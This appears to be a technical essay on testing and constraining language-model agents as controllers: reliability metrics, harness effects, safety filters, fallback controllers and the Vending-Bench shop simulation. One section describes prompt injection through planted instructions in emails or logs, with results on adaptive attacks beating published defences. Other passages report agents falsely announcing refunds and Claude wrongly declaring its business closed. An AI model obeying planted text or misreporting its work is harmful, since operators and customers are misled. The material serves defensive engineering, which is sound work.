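**Consistency.** Each agent attempted each task five times. Outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's attempts that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five attempts succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if they split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two. Two further metrics compare the mix and the order of actions between attempts. The sequences "read, read, write" and "read, write, read" score 1 for mix because they contain each action the same number of times, but only 1/3 for order because turning one into the other takes two edits in a sequence of three.

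Each robustness metric divides accuracy under changed conditions by normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 75% to 60% scores 0.8. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five new versions of each instruction, with typos and abbreviations. They also injected faults into 20% of tool calls and changed the names and formats of the data.

**Predictability.** After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100%. Calibration measures how well confidence matches accuracy, for example whether answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, so random ratings would score 0.5. The Brier score reflects both and is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure) over all tasks.

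**Safety.** GPT-4o read the transcripts and rated the severity of each broken rule as 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The safety score is 1 minus the product of two numbers, the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. An agent that breaks a rule in 1% of tasks, always at the highest severity, scores 0.99. Rabanser and colleagues therefore leave safety out of their overall reliability score, which averages the other three dimensions, and recommend treating safety as a separate hard limit.

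### How much reliability has improved

Over about two years of releases, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and very small ones on GAIA. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's live results page, reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. Calibration and safety improved most. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can do the same task in more ways.

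Four of the tracker's 15 agents show how the scores relate. The last column is 1 − p(1 − p), the Brier score an agent would get if it always gave its average success rate, p, as its confidence.

| Accuracy | Overall reliability | Outcome consistency | Robustness to rewording | Brier score | Brier score of a constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| 74.6% | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
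| 50.3% | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.86 |

The comparison between the two trends is weak because accuracy and overall reliability use different scales. The agent with 16.7% accuracy already scores 0.69 for reliability, so later agents could add at most 0.31. Its outcome consistency is also high, at 0.80, because failing every time counts as consistent. Higher accuracy can also raise the predictability score, since the Brier score of a constant guess rises from 0.75 at 50% accuracy to 0.91 at 90%, even though the guess doesn't distinguish the tasks the agent will fail from those it will complete.

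Two results don't depend on comparing trends. First, even the most repeatable agent in the tracker was far from dependable. Its outcome consistency was 0.87, which, given the possible scores for five runs, means it had mixed results on roughly 14 to 20% of tasks. Second, the agents judged their own work poorly, so an operator can't safely let them decide which of their own actions need review. Only 3 of the 15 had a better Brier score than the constant guess, and the most accurate agent's discrimination was just 0.54.

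The high robustness scores deserve less trust. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that most models handle technical faults well but handle rewording poorly. However, their published fault injector retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. Only 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 10%, of the faults ever reach the agent, which is about 2% of its calls. Nine in ten of the simulated faults are also timeouts, refused connections and error messages, which are easier to detect than a thermometer stuck at 20 °C, because the thermometer still returns a plausible reading.

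The test environment also adds some variation. A second language model plays the customer in τ-bench, and GAIA agents browse the live web, so conditions differ slightly between repeated runs. Errors in the test can affect the scores too. The tracker's maintainers found that agents could find GAIA's answers in a data file and in copies on the web, and that a missing software import made every spreadsheet task fail. They fixed these problems, along with a formula that had given a consistency of zero to any task without five matching outcomes.

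All the tasks are short pieces of software work, which is very different from making heating decisions over a winter. The newest models in the tracker also date from spring 2026, before GPT-6 Astra, so its scores can't show whether the latest models are more repeatable. The method is easier to apply to a new controller than the scores are.

### Success on longer tasks

Khanal and colleagues tested how success changes with task length. They gave ten open-weight models 396 tasks and repeated each task three times. Partial credit in the table is the weighted share of subtasks that the models completed, from 0 to 1.

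| Time a person would need | Up to 5 minutes | 5–30 minutes | 30–120 minutes | Over 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempts that succeeded | 76.3% | 59.8% | 50.5% | 52.1% |
| Partial credit, software | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Partial credit, web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Partial credit, documents | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Longer document tasks were barely harder than short ones, probably because the time a task takes a person was a poor measure of the work involved. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task of the same length.

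Short tests can also mislead people choosing between models. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B each succeeded in about 75% of the shortest tasks, but in the longest tasks Llama succeeded in 54.5% and Qwen3 in 34.3%.

Results from Khanal and colleagues show that longer tasks are harder, but not that one mistake generally leads to others. They argue that it does, and that success therefore falls faster than independent errors would predict. Their example is Qwen3 30B, which succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks and 22.2% of long ones. If a long task is like four short ones in a row, independent errors would give 33%. The same calculation predicts 74% for DeepSeek V3, which scored 84.8%. The average across all ten models also fell less than the formula predicts.

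The study also tried to detect breakdowns from the disorder of an agent's tool calls. It measures disorder as entropy,

H = −Σ p·log₂ p,

where p is each tool's share of the last five calls. Five calls to one tool give 0 bits, and five calls to five different tools give 2.3. The alarm goes off when H exceeds 1.711 bits and has risen since five calls earlier. It flagged 19% of DeepSeek V3's runs on the longest tasks and 13% of MiniMax M2.5's, but no more than 4% for any other model. These two were also the best at the longest tasks, which Khanal and colleagues attribute to ambitious strategies that sometimes spiral out of control.

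A simpler explanation is that the alarm detects variety in the agent's tool calls. With five calls, H can exceed the threshold only if the agent uses at least four different tools. An agent that lists a folder, reads two files, searches the web and writes a summary could set off the alarm while working well. The alarm would not go off for an agent that keeps repeating one failed call, or for the runaway controllers in the BioBlue experiments, which kept making the same kind of addition. An engineer who uses this alarm should pair it with one that detects repetition.

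### Does a run fail because it drifts?

Lee looked for differences between successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task. For each task, Lee listed the tools used in more than half of the successful runs by other model families. A run's adherence is the number of listed tools it used, divided by the number of different tools in the run and the list combined. If the list is search, read and write, a run that uses search, read and email has an adherence of 2/4, or 0.5.

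Adherence was on average 0.060 higher in successful runs than in failed runs of the same model on the same task. The difference is statistically clear but small, and in about 40% of the combinations of model and task with both successful and failed runs, the successful runs didn't have the higher adherence. The difference was not detectable in the first half of a run and became clear only towards the end. After a call to a tool outside the list, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely than the baseline of 18.1% to be outside it too.

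Lee concludes that runs fail because small random deviations build up. The gap appears late, which is consistent with this explanation but also with failure causing the drift, since an agent may start trying unusual tools after its ordinary approach has failed. Lee acknowledges that an unobserved factor could cause both drift and failure, and proposes an experiment that would put drifting runs back on the usual path.

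Until someone runs that experiment, the estimated benefit of restarting is uncertain as well. Lee calculates that restarting the third of runs with the lowest adherence, three quarters of the way through, would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. The calculation depends on the assumption that restarted runs would follow the usual path as closely as successful runs do. But a fresh run is just an average run, and the average success rate in these mixed combinations was about 49%. Restarting also helps little with the 65% of combinations that failed every time, and a shop agent can't restart after it has emailed the supplier.

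### Why a randomness setting of zero is not enough

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word fragment, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly the software picks among them. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely one. Rabanser and colleagues used temperature zero wherever the model allowed it, but outcomes still varied between runs.

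Part of the reason is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. But if the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.01.

On a hosted service, the order of such sums can depend on how many other customers' requests the server is processing at the same time. Changing the order changes the results only slightly, but sometimes two word fragments have almost equal probabilities, and the small change then decides which one is more probable. The model continues its answer from that fragment. In a closed loop, a different answer leads to a different action and a different next reading, and the run may never return to its original course.

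Many reasoning models don't let users set the sampling temperature. Running a fixed model on one's own hardware, with software that always adds numbers in the same order, can make identical prompts give identical answers. This helps engineers replay a failure, but it doesn't make the controller robust. A real thermometer may read 19.31 °C one day and 19.30 °C the next, and the different readings produce different prompts. Repeating a reproducible run ten times tests only one of these cases.

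### The harness changes the score

The software around the model can matter more than any of this. GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, but it needed a special test set-up to do so (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). It scored 70.3% on the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

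ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference for the previous version of the model. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

| GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
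|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |

With the adapter, which also cost less than the standard harness, reasoning effort made almost no difference. An engineer who tested only the standard harness would conclude that this model needs maximum effort. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, benefited in the same way.

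Giving an agent more memory doesn't always help. Khanal and colleagues gave their agents a notepad whose contents appeared in every prompt, and none of the ten models did better on long tasks. Kimi K2.5's partial credit fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Writing the notes used up steps, and the growing notepad filled the prompt.

The Princeton results depend on the harness too. Rabanser and colleagues ran OpenAI's models through an older interface than the one OpenAI used to retain reasoning on ARC-AGI-3. On GAIA they used a general-purpose harness called HAL Generalist. Zhang and colleagues report that on a small set of coding tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 34% with that harness and 68% with one built for coding. A different harness might have made the agents more consistent on GAIA, but neither fact shows that it would have.

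Zhang and colleagues recommend either testing every model in the same harness or testing every combination of model and harness. The second option suits an engineer with two candidate models and two harnesses, because four sets of runs will show whether the better model depends on the harness. The engineer should then repeat the full procedure on the chosen pair, because a high average score in one harness is a poor guide to how often that pair fails twice on the same task.

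### Deliberate disturbances

Unlike random faults, attackers adapt to the controller. Rabanser and colleagues left deliberate attacks out of their metrics, so a high robustness score doesn't show that a model can resist such attacks. In prompt injection, an attacker plants an instruction in material the model will read, such as an email, a web page or a maintenance log. The model receives the planted instruction and the operator's instruction as text in the same prompt, and it may follow the planted one.

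Published defences have held up poorly against determined attackers. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested 12 defences against prompt injection and related attacks, adapting their method to each one. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Those earlier tests had mostly used fixed attacks. Newer models may resist better, but a low success rate against a fixed list of attacks is still weak evidence that a defence works.

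Attackers also benefit from repetition because they need only one success, so their chance of succeeding is pass@k. If a planted instruction works 1% of the time and an attacker can send 500 independent emails, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99^500, or 99.3%. A test should report the success rate per attempt and the number of attempts an attacker could make. It should also report how often the agent still finishes its real task, because an agent that ignores every email is safe from planted instructions but useless. Customers who lie to a shop's agent pose a similar problem without hidden text.

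A controller can follow its instructions perfectly and still get the wrong result if its measurements are false. If a thermometer reads 3 °C too low, a controller set to 21 °C will heat the room to 24 °C, whether it is a language model or a PID loop. Swapped object positions misled RageVLA's robot policy in the same way, even though the camera images still showed the correct positions.

An engineer can use a simulator to test how the language model responds to false sensor readings, by adding a constant error to a reading, freezing it at an old value or replaying the previous day's data. The conventional controller should receive the same false readings, because only the harm beyond what it causes can be attributed to the language model. The model might do better if it also receives a second sensor's reading and detects the disagreement, but it might do worse if someone has planted a note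 in the maintenance log instructing it to ignore the accurate sensor.

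## Putting limits around the model

Tests show how often a controller fails, but they don't stop a bad command from reaching the plant. For that, engineers put ordinary software between the model and the actuator. In the heated room, a command could meet five layers on its way to the heater:

| Layer | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Format and range check | Catches commands that the heater can't carry out | Heater power of 1.7 |
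| Validator | Tests a command and asks the model for a new one if it fails | Full power in a room that is already too warm |
| Safety filter | Changes a command just enough to respect a limit | Full power becomes 58% in a room close to its limit |
| Backup controller | Takes over while the plant can still recover | A thermostat runs the heater |
| Request for help | Lets a person choose between plausible actions | "18 °C tonight only, or every night?" |

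### Format and range checks

Even the simplest check needs a plan for commands that fail it. In *Large Language Model Guided Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control*, Demirel, Fernengel and colleagues simulated a house with a heat pump. Every five minutes, four neural-network controllers each proposed a setting, and a language model either picked one or blended two. Software checked the language model's answer and allowed one retry if it failed. If the retry also failed, the software used PPO, the best of the four controllers.

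With very random sampling, Llama 3.1 8B gave malformed answers to 6.0% of requests when blending, and the fallback ran in 9.3% of steps. At some less random settings, it gave no malformed answers, but the fallback still ran in up to 8.5% of steps. This was probably because some answers broke a rule that a format check alone would miss, such as the requirement that the two weights add up to 1.

The fallback, PPO, also outperformed two of the four language models. Over ten simulated days, PPO alone earned an average daily reward of 221.4. Llama 3.1 8B earned 206.4 and Mistral 7B earned 216.0 when blending, and both did worse when picking. GPT-4.1, which earned up to 232.7, and DeepSeek-Chat beat PPO. Engineers should therefore test the fallback on its own to check whether adding a language model improves the results.

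When a number is out of range, the software can reject it or clamp it, which means replacing it with the nearest permitted value. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual formula, which for heater power between 0 and 1 is max(0, min(1, u)), where u is the requested power. Clamping always produces a command the heater can carry out, but it can hide a unit error. If the model writes 20 for 20%, clamping turns that into full power. Rejection is safer when a value is far outside the range.

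### Asking the model again

A validator returns a failed command to the model with an explanation. Vyas and Mercangöz, in *Autonomous Industrial Control using an Agentic Framework with Large Language Models*, tried this on a small laboratory heater. The heater had to be switched on below 25 °C and off above 27 °C, and a second language-model agent checked each command against this rule. Retries raised the share of correct commands from 60% to 85% with GPT-3.5, and from 99.6% to 99.8% with GPT-4o.

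The temperature was still outside the 25–27 °C band for about half of GPT-4o's 40-minute run, longer than with GPT-3.5. The rule was part of the problem because it switched the heater off only after the temperature had passed 27 °C. Leftover heat then raised the temperature further, so even a model that followed the rule perfectly would not have kept it in the band. Slow answers made this worse. GPT-4, which made a decision only about every 19 seconds, spent the most time outside the band.

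Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) later tested retries on recovery plans in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*. They generated state machines, each a list of 4 to 25 operating states and the permitted moves between them. The model had to find a path from a faulty state to normal operation, and a checker reported any move that wasn't permitted. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini always found a valid path within five retries.

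Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, solved 25% of the largest machines on the first attempt and 30% after retries. If each attempt had an independent 25% chance, it would have solved 82% within six attempts. Retries added little because the model mostly repeated paths it had been told to avoid. The puzzles don't require a language model, since a standard search algorithm finds the shortest path through 25 states almost instantly.

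The same study tested controllers on two real heaters, aiming to hold their average temperature at a target while a fan cooled one of them. A PID controller had an average error of 0.76 degrees, compared with 1.03 for GPT-3.5. In a simulation of the heaters, the errors were 0.21 for PID, 0.62 for GPT-3.5 and 0.82 for GPT-4o.

Retries also slowed the controller. Answers took 34 seconds on average with the real heaters and 12 seconds in the simulation, which paused while the model answered. The real heaters kept running at their old settings while the model revised its answer, so the readings no longer matched its plan and it needed more retries.

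A validator should not rely on the language model's own forecasts. In one example, the correct temperature of a heater rose by only about half a degree in 30 seconds, but the model's forecast was 3.3 degrees too high. A simulator or a tested plant model is a better basis for the check, though an engineer still has to build it. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar framework and leaves the user to supply the validator and the plant model.

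In Vyas and Mercangöz's design, a cautious fallback or a person takes control when the retries run out. Their experiments did not test this handover. After the last retry, the software instead used the latest path or the best heater command available.

### Checking a command against a forecast

Gopali, Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Agentic Control*, used a forecast to check a language model's plans. They took data from a water-treatment test plant and added simulated attacks. The task was to keep a tank's level below 1,000 mm. TimesFM, a general forecasting model, predicted the next 24 readings. If the forecast went over the limit, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite proposed three ways to drain the tank, each with a rate and a duration. Software discarded plans outside the permitted range, subtracted each remaining plan's drainage from the forecast, and chose the plan with the lowest peak.

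The system prevented a breach in 5 of 15 trials (33.3%) and carried out no invalid actions. However, the forecast exceeded the limit in only 8 trials, so 5 out of 8 is a fairer measure. When an older type of neural network made the forecasts, the published rate was 26.7%, but that network predicted a breach in only 4 trials, and the system prevented all 4. Both percentages therefore depend heavily on how often the forecaster predicted a breach.

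These results are also calculated, since no command reached a tank or even a plant simulator. A breach counts as "prevented" if the forecast minus the planned drainage stayed below 1,000 mm. Gopali and colleagues acknowledge that this straight-line subtraction leaves out effects such as sensor lag and changes in inflow.

The absence of invalid actions shows mainly that the range check worked. A few lines of code can block every plan that would fill the tank or drain it too fast, whichever model proposed it. A valid plan can still be inadequate, because the selection rule requires only that it lower the peak. In one trial, the system chose a "controlled slow drain" that left the forecast peak at 1,076 mm. If no plan lowers the peak, the system defaults to monitoring and does nothing about a forecast overflow.

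### Instructions at known failure points

The harness can also intervene with a specific instruction when an agent is about to make a familiar mistake. *FIRE* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) studied agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. In a typical failure, an agent started a server and confirmed that it worked, but the server shut down when the agent's session ended. Agarwal and Jain wrote rules that detect when such a failure is about to happen. One rule sends the agent an instruction to restart the server in a separate session and test it again. Another blocks the agent from opening a damaged database until it has made a copy.

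The main experiment used GPT-5.6 Terra on 14 tasks that the rules covered, with two attempts at each task under every condition. The last column covers the 24 attempts per condition in which software could check for the intended behaviour, for example by testing the restarted server.

| What the harness did | Successful attempts | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11 of 28 (39%) | 11 of 24 |
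| Gave a specific instruction or blocked a command | 17 of 28 (61%) | 22 of 24 |
| Asked for a general review at the same moments | 10 of 28 (36%) | 13 of 24 |
| Asked the agent to verify its result | 11 of 28 (39%) | 14 of 24 |
| Asked the agent to reconsider | 12 of 28 (43%) | 12 of 24 |

The specific instructions appear to have helped, while interrupting the agent with a general request did not, but the evidence is limited. In the planned main comparison, the specific rules beat the general review by 25 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 7 to 46 and a p-value of 0.061. The tasks also came from the set that Agarwal and Jain used to develop the rules, so the experiment didn't test how well the rules work on new tasks. Both researchers co-founded Failproof AI, which develops the software that runs these rules, so an independent replication would make the result more convincing.

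On 87 tasks, a broader set of rules raised the share that GPT-5.6 Sol solved in both attempts (pass^2) from 64.4% to 73.6%. The share it solved at least once rose only from 86.2% to 87.4%, so the rules mostly helped the model repeat its successes and did not supply missing skills. On one task, the agent followed the instruction in both attempts and still failed. The broad rules also intervened in 81 of the 87 tasks and raised costs by 48%, while narrower sets for two other models changed costs by 5% or less.

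A shop could use the same approach to prevent false reports of success. If an agent is about to announce a refund but the log contains no refund call, the harness can prompt it to issue the refund first.

### How a safety filter changes a command

A safety filter corrects a command immediately, without calling the model again. One common kind uses a control barrier function. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016), an early paper on the method, developed it for use in cars.

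The engineer first chooses a function h(x) that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For a room that must not exceed 24 °C, h = 24 − T. If the plant follows dx/dt = f(x) + B(x)u, a command u must satisfy

∇h(x)·(f(x) + B(x)u) ≥ −α·h(x).

The left side is the rate at which h changes under the command, and α is a positive number the engineer chooses. The condition allows h to fall quickly when it is large, far from the limit, but not to fall at all when it reaches zero at the limit. If the condition always holds, h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−αt), so a plant that starts in a safe state stays safe. The function h is a control barrier function only if, in every state, some available command satisfies the condition.

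The filter then finds the permitted command closest to the model's choice. As *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) writes it, the problem is to

minimise ‖u − u_model‖², subject to the condition above.

A command that already satisfies the condition passes unchanged.

Suppose it is 4 °C outside and the room's temperature changes by

dT/dt = −0.01·(T − 4) + 0.5·u

degrees per minute, where u is heater power between 0 and 1. The first term is the heat lost through the walls. With α = 0.1 per minute, the condition becomes

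u ≤ [0.01·(T − 4) + 0.1·(24 − T)] / 0.5.

| Room temperature | Highest power the filter allows |
|---|---|
| 20 °C | 100% (the formula gives 112%) |
| 22 °C | 76% |
| 23 °C | 58% |
| 24 °C | 40% |

The filter limits each minute's temperature rise to a tenth of the remaining gap to the 24 °C limit. At 23 °C, it reduces a command for full power to 58% but passes a 30% command unchanged. At 24 °C, it allows at most 40% power, which exactly replaces the heat the room loses, so the temperature stops rising.

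This calculation doesn't depend on how the model chose its command, so engineers don't have to verify the safety layer again when the main controller changes, as Hobbs and colleagues point out. This is a considerable advantage with language models, which vendors update often, although an updated model still needs testing for comfort and energy use. The weak point of Du and Chan's stability template is that the size of a model's errors is unknown. The filter helps with this problem because it limits the effect of any command, however wrong.

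### When the filter's guarantee fails

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the plant model. Suppose sunlight warms the room by an extra 0.05 °C a minute, which the equation leaves out. If the language model keeps outputting full-power commands, the temperature settles at 24.5 °C, exceeding the limit by the extra heating divided by α. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed plant stays within a somewhat larger set. An engineer who knows the largest likely disturbance can allow for it by lowering the filter's limit, here to 23.5 °C.

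Inaccurate measurements have a similar effect. If the thermometer reads 1 degree too low, the same filter lets the room reach 24.9 °C. A better language model could not correct this, because the filter calculates its limit from the inaccurate reading.

Sometimes no available command is safe. When it is 30 °C outside and the room is at 24 °C, the formula allows at most −12% heater power, but a heater can't cool. The filter has no solution above about 23.3 °C, so the room needs an air conditioner or a higher limit. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) derive tests that can reveal such conflicts in advance for some linear plants in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*. Engineers should run such a test before relying on a filter.

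### Handing over to a simpler controller

In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness during a fast turn over Arizona, and the F-16 fell from more than 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues describe how the jet's automatic collision-avoidance system then levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system only had to recognise the danger and carry out one well-understood manoeuvre, not fly the mission.

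The Simplex architecture applies this idea to software. An untrusted controller normally runs the plant, a trusted one stands by, and a switching rule determines when the trusted one takes over. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the trusted controller can keep the plant within its limits from that state onward. The switch has to happen while the state is still recoverable. In the heated room, the language model would be the untrusted controller and a thermostat the trusted one.

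A state can be within the limits but already beyond recovery. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no driver could stop it in time. A robot cart that can brake at 1 metre per second squared needs v²/2 metres to stop from speed v, so at 1 metre per second it must start braking at least half a metre from an obstacle.

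The handover also takes time. If measuring the distance and applying the brakes take 0.2 seconds, the cart travels another 20 cm, so the handover has to start 70 cm away. If a language model with a 10-second delay had to decide when to brake, the cart would need 10.5 metres. The switching rule should therefore be fast code that is separate from the model. A common method is to shrink the recoverable region by the furthest the plant's state can move in one time step, and to switch when the plant leaves the smaller region.

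For complicated plants, finding the recoverable region is often the hardest part. Engineers can calculate it in advance, which makes the check at run time fast, but the calculated region may be much smaller than the true one, causing needless handovers. They can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre from the current state at every step. This works better when the surroundings change, but long simulations become less accurate.

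The standard design also needs proof that the backup controller is safe, which rules out many controllers that work well in practice. PPO, the heat pump's fallback, is a neural network without such a proof. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the proof with checks made while the system runs. In the paper's case studies, MPC coordinated several robots safely, and neural networks prevented collisions between F-16s even though the controllers sometimes issued unsafe commands.

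*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) stresses that the original Simplex design protects the plant only from faults in the complex controller. The backup controller and the switching rule must still run correctly. If they share a computer with the language model's harness, one crash can stop all three, so separate hardware is safer. Sharing a thermometer is also a risk, because a false reading can mislead both controllers.

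Engineers also have to decide when the language model gets control back. Some systems return it as soon as the plant is safe, and others wait for a release condition, such as ten minutes of normal readings. Waiting seems wiser with a language model because of self-conditioning, and the harness could also clear the model's history before returning control.

Filters and Simplex suit different plants. A filter makes small corrections and leaves the model in control, but *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) warns that filters can cause chattering, or rapid switching. The paper recommends Simplex as an alternative for real-time systems with little computing power.

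### When a robot should ask for help

A person can settle questions that no safety rule covers, such as which of two bowls the owner meant. A model's stated confidence is a poor guide to when it should ask. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, instead measured how confidence related to correct choices on examples. Their method uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns a model's scores into a set of options. For a target success rate of 85%, the basic version works like this:

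1. Engineers collect 400 example situations and label the correct action in each.
2. The language model gives a score to every option, and the engineers note the score of the correct one.
3. They choose a cut-off that the correct option reaches in just over 85% of the examples, here 341 of 400.
4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option that reaches the cut-off. It acts if exactly one remains and otherwise asks a person.

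Suppose the cut-off is 0.2 and someone asks the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave. If the plastic bowl scores 0.50 and the metal bowl 0.35, both are above the cut-off, so the robot asks which one to use. If the plastic bowl scores 0.85 and the metal bowl 0.10, only the plastic bowl is above the cut-off, so the robot puts it in the microwave without asking.

On average, the set will include the correct option at least 85% of the time, provided that new situations come from the same source as the examples. Ren and colleagues set the cut-off slightly lower, which keeps more options in the set, so that they can be 99% confident in the result from one set of examples. The method can meet the target even when the scores are inaccurate. In a kitchen task, GPT-3.5 met it despite a bias towards answers labelled D and E, but asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for PaLM 2.

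The basic method fails on tasks with several steps, because the robot's earlier actions affect the situations it meets later. Ren and colleagues therefore treat a whole run as one example and use the lowest score the correct action gets at any step. The guarantee then covers completing the run without a wrong choice, but not what happens after a mistake, since that run already counts as a failure.

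A real robot arm that sorted toy food had a 74% success rate when it could ask for help, against a target of 75%, and 38% when it never asked. It asked for help in 92% of runs and 58% of steps. At the same rate per step, a controller that acts once a minute would ask about 35 questions an hour. The arm used PaLM 2, an old model, and with a newer one it might ask much less often.

The guarantee also assumes that the robot sees the scene correctly, carries out its chosen action and gets the right answer from the person. In the kitchen, the robot chose correctly in 87% of trials but completed only 76%. A person who gets 35 questions an hour may start to answer carelessly. Asking works only if the plant can wait, so another controller may have to keep it safe until the reply arrives.

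### What the layers miss

A plant can stay safe without doing its job. A room at 12 °C satisfies the 24 °C limit but is too cold. A filter can cause this kind of failure, as *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) shows, by adding resting points that the original controller didn't have or by making the plant cycle forever. For example, a robot heading for a point behind a pillar may stop in front of it because the filter blocks every forward movement and the controller never steers around it. Engineers should therefore measure performance with all the layers switched on and record how often each one intervenes. Frequent interventions suggest that the model is poor or the limits are too tight.

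Safety layers also protect only against harms that someone has defined. A temperature limit doesn't prevent stale air. In a shop, a limit of $500 per order would allow fifty orders in a day. A better safe set uses h = budget − total spending, which blocks any order larger than the money left. But a spending limit can't stop the agent from promising customers a refund that the shop doesn't offer. Allowing only a short list of actions is usually safer than listing forbidden ones, because it also blocks actions that nobody thought of. Even so, an agent allowed to send emails can do harm that a list of permitted tools won't prevent.

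Finally, some tasks have no safe state to return to. A cart can stop, an aircraft can circle and a spacecraft can stay in a safe orbit, but a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway creates a new danger. Switching off the cooling in a server room is also dangerous. Software agents often have the same problem. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) adapts safety filters to these agents, using a monitor that scores each action and a fallback policy that steers the agent to a safe alternative instead of just refusing. The approach is promising, but there is no equation for how a shop's customers will react, so the shop's monitor can't give the same guarantee as the filter in the heated room.

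If there is no safe state, the operator may be able to create one before the model starts work. For example, a shop's software can hold outgoing emails for ten minutes, place orders only with suppliers that accept cancellations, and require a person's approval for payments it can't reverse. These measures give a person or another program time to stop a mistake before it becomes permanent.

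## Moving from simulation to live operation

Delayed emails and cancellable orders limit the damage from a mistake, but an owner still has to decide when to let a model run a real shop. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, started with a simulated vending machine in early 2025, then put real machines in offices, and then opened a store and a café.

### A simulated vending machine

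*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes a simulated vending machine business in which each task is easy. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It finds products and wholesalers with a search tool and orders by email. A sub-agent, which stands in for a human helper, stocks the machine, sets the prices and collects the cash. GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculates each day's sales from the prices, the weekday, the season, the weather and the variety of products.

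A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is net worth, which counts unsold stock at its wholesale price. Each model had five runs, and one person did the task once through a chat interface. The table shows four of the nine models.

| | Average net worth | Worst run | Fewest units sold in a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 0 |
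| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 0 |
| One person | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 108 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the person on average, but only three of its five runs made money. In its worst run, it sold nothing and lost $24 to twelve daily fees. An owner gets only one run, so the result could be much worse than the average.

The comparison with the person is rough because the person worked for five hours and reached day 67, while o3-mini's runs lasted up to 222 days, which gave it more time to earn. Net worth also overstated how well the best Sonnet run did, because the agent kept ordering new products instead of using what it had in storage. Of the ten runs by Sonnet and o3-mini, only one ended with more than $500 in cash.

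Most breakdowns began when the agent read a delivery date in a supplier's email and assumed, on the morning of that date, that the goods had arrived. It told the sub-agent to stock the machine, and the sub-agent reported an error because the delivery came later in the day. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem. In one run, Sonnet instead declared the business closed, and when the $2 fee continued, it tried to report a cybercrime to the FBI. In another, o3-mini began to write out the names of its tools instead of calling them, and continued for about 1,300 messages until the run ended.

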